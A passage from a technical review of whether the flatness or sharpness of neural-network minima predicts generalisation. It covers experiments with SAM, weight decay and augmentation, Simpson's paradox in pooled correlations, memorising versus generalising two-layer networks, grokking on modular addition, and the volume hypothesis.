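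The table gives means for ResNet-18 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Disagreement is the percentage of test images on which two runs predict different classes. Accuracies are in per cent, and training accuracy is the published test accuracy plus the gap between training and test accuracy.

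| Condition | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Disagreement | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 72.0 | 0.186 | 28.2 | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 72.1 | 0.174 | 28.1 | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 0.108 | 16.8 | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100 | 80.2 | 0.096 | 16.2 | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 88.6 | 0.077 | 12.1 | 3.940 | 2,903 |
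| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7 | 90.8 | 0.014 | 6.9 | 5.571 | 4,971 |

The baseline networks had the flattest minima and the lowest test accuracy. Networks trained with augmentation and SAM had the sharpest minima and did best on every performance measure. They classified 71.4 per cent of artificially corrupted images correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent for the baseline. Their predictions also agreed more closely with one another, partly because they were more accurate. Two networks that are each right on 90.8 per cent of images can disagree on at most 18.4 per cent. VGG19 showed broadly the same pattern. Its relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, rose from 7.4 for the baseline to 1,609 with augmentation and SAM, while accuracy rose from 78.2 to 90.3 per cent.

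These results contradict the claim that flatter networks always generalise better, but they do not show that sharper networks always do. With batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay raised VGG19's relative flatness from 0.8 to 237 and lowered its accuracy from 86.5 to 83.6 per cent. SAM with a very small radius made ResNet-18 flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. On TinyImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes, SAM raised a pre-trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent while its Fisher–Rao norm fell from 0.479 to 0.427. Mason-Williams and colleagues found no level of sharpness that was best across tasks, and they leave open whether sharpness plays a causal role.

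### How pooling reverses a correlation

The same experiment shows that the answer can depend on which networks a study compares. The table gives ResNet-18's results for each combination of batch size and learning rate in two of the six conditions.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Baseline: accuracy | Baseline: relative flatness | Augmentation and SAM: accuracy | Augmentation and SAM: relative flatness |
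|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 34.6 | 90.8 | 4,971 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 76.7 | 27.9 | 92.1 | 7,533 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 83.8 | 16.6 | 93.1 | 1,173 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 85.0 | 8.8 | 93.3 | 2,354 |

Among the four baselines, the flatter network is more accurate in all six pairs, so τ is 1. Among the four settings with augmentation and SAM, the flatter network is more accurate in four of the six pairs, so τ is 0.33. Pooling all eight adds 16 pairs that compare a baseline with a regularised network, and the sharper network is more accurate in all of them. The flatter network is then more accurate in only 10 of the 28 pairs, and τ falls to −0.29. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

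The reversal arises because augmentation improves test accuracy and also tends to raise measured sharpness. Accuracy improves because the network learns from the altered images which changes do not affect the label, and sharpness tends to rise because those images make the training set harder to fit. These differences between groups outweigh the smaller differences within each group.

Other studies show the same pattern. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Andriushchenko and colleagues, sharpness was a good guide to how well ResNets generalised when they shared augmentation and mixup settings, but not across settings. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, trained 20 networks with each of four augmentation strategies. Within each strategy, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps (the difference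 between performance on training data and on new data), with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.73. Yet the networks trained without augmentation had the largest gap even though they were the flattest, with an average sharpness of 2.5 compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the others.

A correlation within one group does not establish a cause either. The baseline ResNets trained with the higher learning rate were flatter and more accurate, but the learning rate could have improved accuracy in some other way. In the CLIP experiment, a higher learning rate also reduced sharpness but made accuracy on shifted data worse.

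### Training loss and confidence

Both of the measures that Mason-Williams and colleagues rely on also respond to how far training has progressed. For a classifier's final layer, Taleghani and colleagues derived the trace of the Hessian on a single image:

trace = [Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] × ‖φ‖²

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ is the vector of features that reaches the layer. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones share the remaining probability equally. If the correct class has a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.189. At 0.999 it is 0.002, so the trace is about 94 times smaller for the same features, although the predicted class is the same. In relative flatness, larger weights offset part of the decline, but, as in the one-weight classifier, not once the network is confident enough.

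The Fisher–Rao norm depends more directly on the training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the weights, and this gradient shrinks towards zero as a network fits its data more closely. Some regularised networks fitted their training data less closely than the baselines did. ResNet-18 with augmentation and SAM misclassified 2.3 per cent of its training images, while the baseline misclassified almost none. A vision transformer trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10 reached only about 74 per cent training accuracy, and its relative flatness was 38,466, compared with 347 for a baseline that had fitted the data. Part of the large rise in sharpness under augmentation may therefore be due to incomplete fitting.

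Confidence could also explain the link with calibration. Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to be overconfident on new images. Lowering their confidence usually reduces calibration error, and by the formula above it also raises curvature. In ResNet-18, weight decay improved calibration and nearly doubled sharpness while leaving test accuracy almost unchanged. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, had earlier found that better-calibrated networks typically have sharper minima across several model classes.

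Differences in training loss do not fully explain differences in sharpness. In another experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels randomised, and every network reached 100 per cent training accuracy with a loss of about 0.0001. They then measured sharpness on the original labels. The rise in the Fisher–Rao norm, from 0.031 to 283, is misleading because a network that has memorised random labels is confidently wrong about the original ones, so its loss on them is high and it is not at a minimum of that loss. Relative flatness avoids this problem because the final layer's curvature does not depend on the labels. It rose by 40 per cent, from 33.7 to 47.1, which is better evidence that the learned function affects sharpness, though the effect is far smaller than the one under augmentation.

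Even so, relative flatness depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. If a final layer has two weights and the second is attached to a hidden unit that always outputs zero, weights of (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the same output for every input. The curvature is also the same, but the squared length of the weight vector rises from 1 to 2, so relative flatness doubles. Mason-Williams and colleagues' interpretation also depends on "function complexity", which they acknowledge still needs a formal definition. Without an independent measurement of complexity, the greater sharpness of regularised networks cannot confirm that they have learned more complex functions.

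To remove the influence of confidence, Andriushchenko and colleagues divided each network's class scores by their standard deviation, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the measured sharpness. They also limited their CIFAR-10 comparison to networks with at most 1 per cent training error, because further from a minimum the measure mostly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. Sharpness still did not predict test error across training conditions, so differences in confidence and training loss cannot be the only reason for the weak link.

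### Why SAM can raise measured sharpness

Although SAM was designed to find flat minima, Mason-Williams and colleagues got mixed results when they added it to augmentation. The average change in loss after small random changes to the weights fell from 0.191 to 0.130, but the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness both rose. When they used the original images instead of the augmented ones, the average change in loss also rose, from 0.016 to 0.020.

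These measures can disagree because SAM does not minimise any of them. It lowers the worst loss within a fixed distance of the current weights, counting a change of 0.01 as equally large for every weight. Relative flatness grows with both the curvature and the squared weights, so it doubles if training with SAM halves the final layer's curvature while the squared weights grow fourfold. SAM also acts on all layers together, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues computed relative flatness for the final layer only, so a network can become flatter overall while that layer becomes sharper. They similarly argue that SAM makes the loss robust to certain nearby changes, which does not guarantee a low value on other measures.

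Incomplete fitting matters here too. The table shows how ResNet-18's results changed as SAM's radius increased, with the other settings at their baseline values.

| SAM radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 72.0 | 34.6 |
| 0.0025 | 100 | 73.3 | 22.3 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 74.2 | 57.9 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 77.4 | 70.2 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| 0.25 | 93.3 | 83.5 | 4,876 |
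| 0.5 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 4,156 |

Relative flatness stays below 100 while the networks still fit the training set, and jumps to nearly 5,000 once they no longer fit it. SAM improved test accuracy well before this jump, so the improvement does not depend on very sharp minima.

### Better measures

Some researchers argue that sharpness fails as a predictor because the usual measures capture the wrong aspect of curvature. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the trace with the soft rank of the Hessian:

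soft rank = Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues and λ is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing, so the soft rank roughly counts the directions in which the loss is noticeably curved. Take eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.0001 with λ = 0.01. The trace is about 11 and the soft rank is 1.999. If the largest eigenvalue increases to 1,000, the trace rises to about 1,001 but the soft rank only to 2.000.

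This largely answers the rescaling objection. With λ = 0.01, the two equivalent minima in the previous section, whose traces are 2 and 100.01, have soft ranks of 0.995 and 0.9999. Shoham and colleagues add that weight decay penalises extreme rescalings during training. They also point out that as λ approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which rescaling does not change.

They also derived an estimate of the expected gap between training and test loss. For a well-calibrated network with many training examples, the gap is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of examples, provided the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. A soft rank of 500 with 10,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.05. If the network is not calibrated, the estimate needs a further factor, roughly the ratio of its error to its uncertainty.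 One cannot estimate this factor from the training data if the network has overfitted, because the ratio approaches zero on the training set while growing on new data.

Shoham and colleagues tested the measure on three small architectures, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples. The soft rank correlated with the generalisation gap at τ = 0.84, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The prediction became less accurate as networks grew more overfitted or less well calibrated. The correlation pools networks trained on different data sets and numbers of examples, which also affect the gap, so it is weaker evidence about networks trained on the same data. They did not test the large transformers on which adaptive sharpness had failed.

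Taleghani and colleagues adapted relative flatness to convolutional networks that average their features over the image before classifying it. They computed it exactly, without the random sampling common for large Hessians. Across 84 pre-trained ResNet-18 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, relative flatness had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the gap in loss. Part of this correlation comes from the choice of optimiser, since networks trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) were generally sharper and had larger gaps than those trained with SGD and momentum. The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16, so computing the measure exactly did not make it reliable across architectures.

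Both papers predict the generalisation gap rather than test error. The ResNet-18 trained with a SAM radius of 0.5 had a gap of only 1.6 percentage points but classified just 62.9 per cent of test images correctly, because it had also failed to learn the training set. A measure of the gap can help choose between networks only if they fit their training data about equally well.

### Flatness as a stand-in

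Flatness may instead be a proxy for some more basic property of the learned solution. An optimiser that tends to find flat solutions would then also tend to find solutions with that property, and flatness would predict test error only in settings where the two are correlated. This would explain why the correlation between flatness and test error changes with the training conditions. For CLIP networks, the useful property on shifted data may be how much of the pre-trained features fine-tuning preserves, and a high learning rate increases flatness but preserves less of those features. In the small networks of Shoham and colleagues, the number of curved directions predicted the gap much better than their total curvature did, which makes that number a candidate for the more basic property.

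The correlation studies are consistent with the proxy view but do not establish it, because changing the learning rate, augmentation or optimiser changes flatness and other properties together. The proxy view predicts that some flat solutions lack the underlying property and that these generalise badly.

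## Flat solutions that memorise: two-layer networks and modular arithmetic

Even networks with one hidden layer can have flat solutions that generalise badly. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) chose a task simple enough for them to work out which solutions are flattest. Each input x is a list of d entries, each equal to 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two, y = x₁x₂.

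They asked whether every flattest exact fit generalises, and whether SAM finds a fit that does. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and ran SAM on one example at a time. Theory shows that this version, with small steps and a small radius, tends to find exact fits with a low trace. The answers depended on small details of the architecture.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that generalises? |
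|---|---|---|
| Without bias | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a trainable constant added to a unit's input. The simplified batch normalisation divides each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the training set, and the simplified layer normalisation divides the vector of hidden outputs by its Euclidean length.

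Without a bias, flatness is enough to generalise, because once the number of examples n exceeds roughly d log d, the flattest exact fits have an expected squared error of at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that a low trace keeps the weights small, which limits the capacity of the remaining functions. With batch normalisation, the proof requires a specially arranged training set, but SAM did well without one. In a run with d = 30, the four largest hidden units computed almost exactly ±x₁ ± x₂. One of them had weights of 18.581 and −18.582 on the two relevant entries and a combined weight of 0.02 on the other 28.

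### What a bias term changes

A hidden unit without a bias is active on one side of a plane through the origin, so it responds to about half of all inputs. The inputs here are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and a bias can shift the plane so that it cuts off a single corner. The unit is then active for one training example and no other input. A network with one such unit per example fits the training set and outputs zero everywhere else. With d = 30 and n = 100 training examples, it is correct on 100 of about 1.07 billion inputs.

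No exact fit has a lower trace than the best network of this kind. When the loss is half the squared error, the trace at an exact fit is the average over the training examples of ‖gᵢ‖², where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. If a single unit is active, with output r and outgoing weight y/r, then

‖gᵢ‖² = r² + (d + 1)/r²

This quantity is never less than 2√(d + 1), which it reaches when r² = √(d + 1). Wen and colleagues proved that using several active units instead of one cannot lower this minimum. A network with four units, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂, also reaches the minimum and computes the right answer for every input. The flattest solutions therefore include a network that generalises perfectly as well as one that is useless on new inputs.

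SAM did not find the solution that generalises perfectly. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. It also failed to generalise well when a smooth activation function replaced the ReLU, although no theorem guarantees flat memorising solutions in that case. Weight decay may account for part of the baseline's advantage, so this comparison alone does not show that seeking flatness caused SAM's worse generalisation.

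SAM's failure in this case would still be compatible with a narrower hypothesis, that SAM works by finding flat minima and succeeds only where all the flattest minima generalise. Wen and colleagues expected this hypothesis to hold before they ran their experiments, but the network with layer normalisation contradicts it. Some of that network's flattest solutions also memorise, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly, even when the researchers fixed the size of the first-layer weights so that SAM could not reduce sharpness just by enlarging them. Since flatness does not separate the solutions that generalise from those that memorise in this network, something else about SAM's path must have led it to one that generalises. An improvement from SAM is therefore not evidence that flatness caused it.

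Flat minima can also generalise poorly for reasons other than memorisation. Plain gradient descent is known to generalise optimally for convex losses. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) proved in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that, for the same losses, an idealised sharpness-aware method can converge to a flat minimum with a strictly higher test loss. SAM itself may converge to a minimum that is not flat.

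### When the flattest solutions do generalise

In June 2026, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar proved in *Flatness and Generalization* that flatness can help for a broader class of problems. They studied multi-index models, in which the label depends only on the input's components along a few fixed directions. The inputs are Gaussian, and the learner is a two-layer network without biases, with a ReLU or related activation function.

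Their first step removes the rescaling problem. If each ReLU unit's incoming weights are scaled to length 1 and its outgoing weight is then aⱼ, the lowest trace that rescaling can achieve is about √d × Σ|aⱼ|. Even at this minimum, every exact fit has a trace of at least order √d. If the units point away from the directions that matter, the trace is at least about √n times higher, or 100 times for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Rescaling therefore cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest ones.

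That result covers one class of bad solutions. To prove that all the flattest solutions generalise, Vardhan and colleagues also assume that the label is a sum of functions of single directions and that a small network can approximate it very closely. The label noise must also have a standard deviation below roughly 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden units and n is the number of training examples. For 5,000 units and 500 examples, the sizes in their experiments, this is about 0.0006, while the labels are of order 1. Under these conditions, the excess test loss of the flattest solutions shrinks as n grows.

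In their experiments, the link was also poor for ReLU networks when the label depended on a single direction, and absent for a target that two-layer networks cannot approximate well. There is also no general guarantee that SAM, or gradient descent with large steps, reaches the flattest solutions.

Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier counterexample to its discrete inputs. The memorising network needs every training input to be a corner of the convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them all). They argue that this is unlikely for Gaussian inputs when n = d, but d Gaussian points in d dimensions are almost surely all corners of their hull. With d = 100 and a bias, a hidden unit can respond to one training input and ignore any new input whose component in that direction is below nearly 10. This component follows a standard normal distribution, so the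 unit will practically never respond to new data. The missing bias therefore looks more important than the type of input, although Vardhan and colleagues state that their results extend to networks with a bias. For networks without one, the two papers agree that the flattest solutions can generalise.

### Flatness during grokking

Constructing solutions by hand doesn't show which ones a network passes through during training. This is easier to observe in grokking, where a network first memorises its training set and generalises only much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands more steps. The standard example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a number p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Networks that grok this task typically represent numbers with sine and cosine waves, which suit arithmetic that wraps around.

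In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic with weight decay and tracked its relative flatness, a measure that is low at flat minima. The measure stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply when it began to generalise. Neural collapse, the clustering of a network's features by class, had already begun during memorisation.

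To test for a causal role, they subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, so that training favoured sharp solutions. With this penalty, a ResNet-10 stayed at about 60 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 78 per cent at best. A vision transformer reached about 38 per cent instead of 43 per cent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy recovered, and the sharpness of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation, provided the learned features represent the data well.

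These experiments do not isolate flatness. Relative flatness in the final layer depends strongly on confidence, so penalising flatness also discourages confident predictions, and Han and colleagues note that the penalty conflicts with the ordinary training loss for this reason. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the penalty, which may have helped the recovery. Even 60 per cent accuracy on ten classes shows substantial generalisation. They report that encouraging flatter minima does not substantially improve generalisation, and suggest that this is because SGD already finds flat minima. But the penalty could also have reduced accuracy through some effect other than the loss of flatness, which would explain why penalising flatness hurts while encouraging it helps little.

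The volume of the minimum, another measure of width, moves the opposite way. When Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the volume shrank while the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order, which reflects the curvature of the loss. This quantity began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. It also grew 30- to 50-fold on operations that the network never learned to generalise, so its growth is not enough to produce grokking.

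### SAM with and without weight decay

If flatness drives the transition, pushing a memorising network towards flatter solutions should make it generalise. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) tested this prediction on addition modulo 97 and 113, using one- and two-layer transformers. The four training conditions were no regularisation, SAM alone, weight decay alone, and both together. Each ran from five random seeds, with nine radii for SAM. A run counted as generalising once its training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99 per cent.

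None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, while 99 per cent of the 200 runs with weight decay did, with or without SAM. The table gives results for the one-layer network with p = 97, using the largest radius for SAM alone and the radius at which the network generalised fastest for SAM with weight decay.

| Condition | SAM radius | Runs that generalised | Mean validation accuracy, % | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
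|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | – | 0 of 5 | 25.9 | 0.0017 |
| SAM alone | 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34.0 | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay alone | – | 5 of 5 | 99.9 | 0.16 |
| SAM and weight decay | 1 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 0.73 |

SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue about 175-fold compared with no regularisation, but the network still failed to learn the rule, so flatness is not sufficient for grokking under these conditions. The networks were not purely memorising, since their accuracy was well above the 1 per cent or so expected from guessing. A network that had memorised 30 per cent of all ordered pairs and treated a + b and b + a alike would get about 30 per cent of the remaining pairs right. This would match many of the results, but Harwani describes a 30 per cent split of unordered pairs, which would rule out this explanation. With some radii the average reached 45 per cent, so a few runs may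 have been partway through the transition when training ended.

Harwani also concludes that flatness is not necessary for generalisation. The networks trained with weight decay were sharper than those that memorised, but part of this difference may again come from confidence, which can keep growing without weight decay. The range of values is stronger evidence. Across all settings, average relative flatness ranged from 9 to 42,300 in conditions with near-perfect validation accuracy and from 0.06 to 12,300 in conditions where no run generalised. These ranges overlap so much that no useful threshold separates the two groups.

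SAM did make a difference when weight decay was present. The next table gives the mean epoch at which networks generalised. For SAM, it uses the radius that led to the fastest generalisation in each setting.

| Layers | p | Weight decay alone | SAM and weight decay | Radius | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 11,169 | 2,798 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 113 | 5,538 | 1,639 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 97 | 6,770 | 4,255 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
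| 2 | 113 | 11,266 | 5,616 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

A SAM step needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so SAM's advantage is about half as large when measured in computation, and for the two-layer network with p = 97 it becomes a disadvantage. Timing also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4,740 epochs in the first row for weight decay alone.

Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness because the speed-up tended to grow with the radius until SAM's approximation broke down. In the one-layer networks, though, the fastest combination ended at sharper minima than weight decay alone, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.73 against 0.16 for p = 97. These values are from the end of training, so SAM may still have flattened the path earlier. It could equally have sped up the transition in a way largely unrelated to the sharpness of the final solution.

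### Two networks with the same trace

To explain why weight decay matters more than flatness, Harwani returned to the task y = x₁x₂ and compared a network that memorises with one that generalises. In an example with d = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs and n = 100 training examples. The active unit in each network outputs r = 2.

The memorising network has one unit for each training example xᵢ. Its incoming weights are 2xᵢ, its bias is −18 and its outgoing weight is yᵢ/2. On its own example, the unit's total input is 2 × 10 − 18 = 2, so the network outputs 2 × yᵢ/2 = yᵢ. Any other input differs in at least one entry, so the total is −2 or less and the ReLU outputs zero.

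The generalising network uses only C = 2 entries, x₁ and x₂. It has 2² = 4 units, one for each pair of signs (z₁, z₂). Each unit has incoming weights 2z₁ and 2z₂ on those entries and zero elsewhere, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of z₁z₂/2. The unit whose signs match those of x₁ and x₂ receives 4 − 2 = 2. The other three receive −2 or less and contribute nothing, so the network outputs the matching unit's z₁z₂, the correct label.

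On every training example, each network has exactly one active unit. The derivative of the output with respect to the outgoing weight is 2, the derivatives for the ten incoming weights are ½ in size, and so is the one for the bias. The squared gradient is therefore

4 + 10 × ¼ + ¼ = 6.75

and since it is the same for every example, 6.75 is also the trace of the Hessian for both networks. This is close to the lowest possible trace, 2√11 ≈ 6.63. The weights are very different in size.

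| | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Correct outputs, of 1,024 | 100 | 1,024 |
| Hessian trace | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Squared incoming weights | 4,000 | 32 |
| Squared biases | 32,400 | 16 |
| Squared outgoing weights | 25 | 1 |
| Total squared norm | 36,425 | 49 |

The memorising network needs another unit for every new example, so its squared norm grows in proportion to the size of the training set, while the generalising network stays the same size. Most of the difference comes from the large biases, but without them the squared norms would still be 4,025 for the memorising network and 33 for the generalising one. Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network, while the trace favours neither.

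This agrees with an earlier explanation of grokking, that generalising solutions produce the same outputs with smaller weights than memorising solutions and eventually replace them under weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports that five network configurations began to generalise at nearly the same typical weight size, 0.022, whatever their architecture or activation function. But Harwani cites work in which a different optimiser found generalising solutions at much higher norms, and does not claim a universal threshold.

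### How SAM can make a memorising solution unstable

The same construction suggests why SAM might speed up the transition. Suppose that the weights are a small distance δ from a minimum, along a direction in which the curvature is ℓ. A gradient descent step multiplies δ by 1 − ηℓ, hence the limit of 2/η on the curvature. SAM takes the gradient a little further uphill, where it is steeper. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, approximate a SAM step by the multiplier

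1 − ηℓ(1 + γℓ)

where γ is SAM's radius divided by a constant that stands in for the length of the gradient. The minimum is stable if ηℓ(1 + γℓ) is below 2, which is a stricter condition than for gradient descent.

In the memorising network, the examples use separate units, so their gradients are at right angles and the trace divides equally among 100 directions, each with a curvature of 6.75/100 = 0.0675. With η = 10 and γ = 10, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 0.2 and SAM up to 0.1, so both can stay at this solution.

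When weight decay shrinks the scale r from 2 to 1, the squared norm falls from 36,425 to 9,200, but the trace rises to 1 + 11 = 12 and the curvature to 0.12. The gradient descent multiplier is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a small displacement shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The SAM multiplier is 1 − 1.2 × 2.2 = −1.64, so the displacement grows by 64 per cent at each step and the weights leave the minimum. For these settings, the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent and unstable under SAM when r is between about 0.75 and 1.12. Harwani proves that such a range exists in general and proposes that weight decay brings the network into this range, so that SAM escapes the memorising solution sooner than gradient descent does.

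The theorem covers leaving the memorising solution but does not cover settling at the generalising one, which SAM cannot do in this construction. Among the 100 examples, at least one pair of signs occurs 25 times or more, and those examples all use the same unit. At r = 2 their gradients share components with a total squared length of 4.75, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.25 × 4.75 = 1.19, about 18 times that of the memorising network. Changing r cannot bring it below 0.87, so with η = 10 even plain gradient descent is unstable at the four-unit solution, whatever its scale.

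At any exact fit to n examples with squared error, the Hessian has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so the largest is at least the trace divided by n. The memorising network's largest eigenvalue equals this lower bound. When training uses all the examples at each step, as Harwani's modular-addition runs did, no solution with the same trace is more stable. The stability result can explain why SAM leaves a memorising solution, but not why SAM would then find a generalising one. Treating γ as constant is also a simplification, because the gradient shrinks to zero at the minimum.

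Chang and Khanna argue that small batches instead lead SGD and SAM to favour solutions in which many examples share units over equally flat ones that handle examples separately. They derive this from a condition that guarantees instability and is harder for shared solutions to meet, but a solution that fails to meet it can still be unstable. With batches of one, each step acts along a single gradient, and all these gradients have a squared length of 6.75 in both networks at r = 2. The expected squared displacement therefore shrinks if η is below 2/6.75 ≈ 0.30 and grows if it is above, so the stability limit on η is the same for both networks. Chang and Khanna's experiments showed faster convergence near solutions that use fewer input entries, but the higher curvature of those solutions could also explain this.

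### Other tasks and optimisers

Harwani found a similar speed-up from SAM on image and text classification, where it is harder to tell which mechanism makes a network generalise. Some of the thresholds for generalisation were low, such as 54 per cent validation accuracy on film reviews with two possible labels. Harwani showed that SAM alone is not enough for modular addition, but did not establish this for images or text.

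Networks learn many tasks without a separate memorising phase. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) tests a harder version of the constructed task, in which the label is the product of three of 20 entries. Training and validation accuracy both reached 99 per cent within 100 steps in all three runs, and the weights were larger after generalisation than when the network first fitted its training data. The large gap in norm between Harwani's two networks therefore need not appear when a network learns such a rule by training.

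Comparisons between optimisers also depend on tuning. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, plain SGD could not fit the training set for modular addition with the learning rate and weight decay that worked for AdamW. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) tuned each method separately, and SGD generalised in all three runs at low weight decay, after a median of 800 steps at its best setting.

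Comparisons of training speed also depend on how speed is defined. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, studied Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all the directions it affects. An approximate version that needs less computation first reached 95 per cent validation accuracy after 1,395 steps, compared with 1,750 for standard Muon. But its accuracy often collapsed afterwards, and it took 3,800 steps to stay above the threshold. Harwani recorded the first epoch at which a run met the accuracy criterion, so the speed-ups from SAM could change if runs had to keep meeting it.

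Networks that grok can learn different features depending on the optimiser. When networks trained with AdamW began to generalise, their representations of the input numbers relied on a few wave frequencies, while those trained with Muon used many frequencies about equally. The largest singular value, which measures how strongly the weights can amplify a signal, was 5.5 for Muon and 15.9 for AdamW. Wang measured the frequencies only coarsely, but the representations had moved equally far from their starting values under both optimisers, so Muon had not simply left them unchanged.

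## Networks found by random sampling

Neither the width of a minimum nor the use of SAM reliably separates networks that generalise from networks that memorise. Generalisation may not need a special optimiser. According to the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit real data compute simple functions that also predict new data well, so almost any way of fitting the data would find one. If so, the architecture explains most of what others attribute to gradient descent.

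The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents the more common view, that gradient-based training itself favours solutions that generalise.

Random sampling can test whether networks need the optimiser's bias to generalise well. The procedure draws a network's weights at random, discards the network if it makes any mistake on the training set, and repeats until a network fits every training example. Only the architecture can make this procedure favour one fit over another. If the networks found this way predict new data as well as trained networks do, the optimiser's bias is not necessary for good generalisation.

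### From parameters to functions

The argument for the architecture starts from the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2021). Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

The differences can be large even for a single hidden unit. Suppose the unit computes relu(wx + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, with w, b and its outgoing weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If b and w + b are both at most zero, which has a probability of 3/8, the unit outputs zero on all these inputs and its outgoing weight makes no difference. If a function instead requires all three numbers to be within 0.01 of particular values, the probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. For this unit alone, a function that works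 without it is therefore 375,000 times as probable as one that requires it, and each further required unit multiplies the ratio by a similar factor. Other units in the layer could fill the same role, but this only multiplies the probability of the function that requires one by about the number of units.

Random weights therefore tend to produce simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues express it as a prior P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters give the function f. If we keep only the functions that fit a training set S, Bayes' rule gives each of them the posterior probability

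P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. If three functions fit, with priors of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹, random sampling returns the first 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Volume and curvature

Volume is related to the width of a minimum but differs from it. Near a minimum, the settings whose loss is at most c above the lowest value form an ellipsoid, which extends √(2c/h) along a direction with curvature h. Its volume depends on the product of all the curvatures, whereas the trace is their sum. In two dimensions, curvatures of 100 and 1 give the same area as curvatures of 10 and 10, but the first pair's trace is about five times as large.

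Small differences in width also compound across dimensions. In a network with a million parameters, a region that is 1 per cent wider than another in every direction has about 10⁴³²¹ times its volume.

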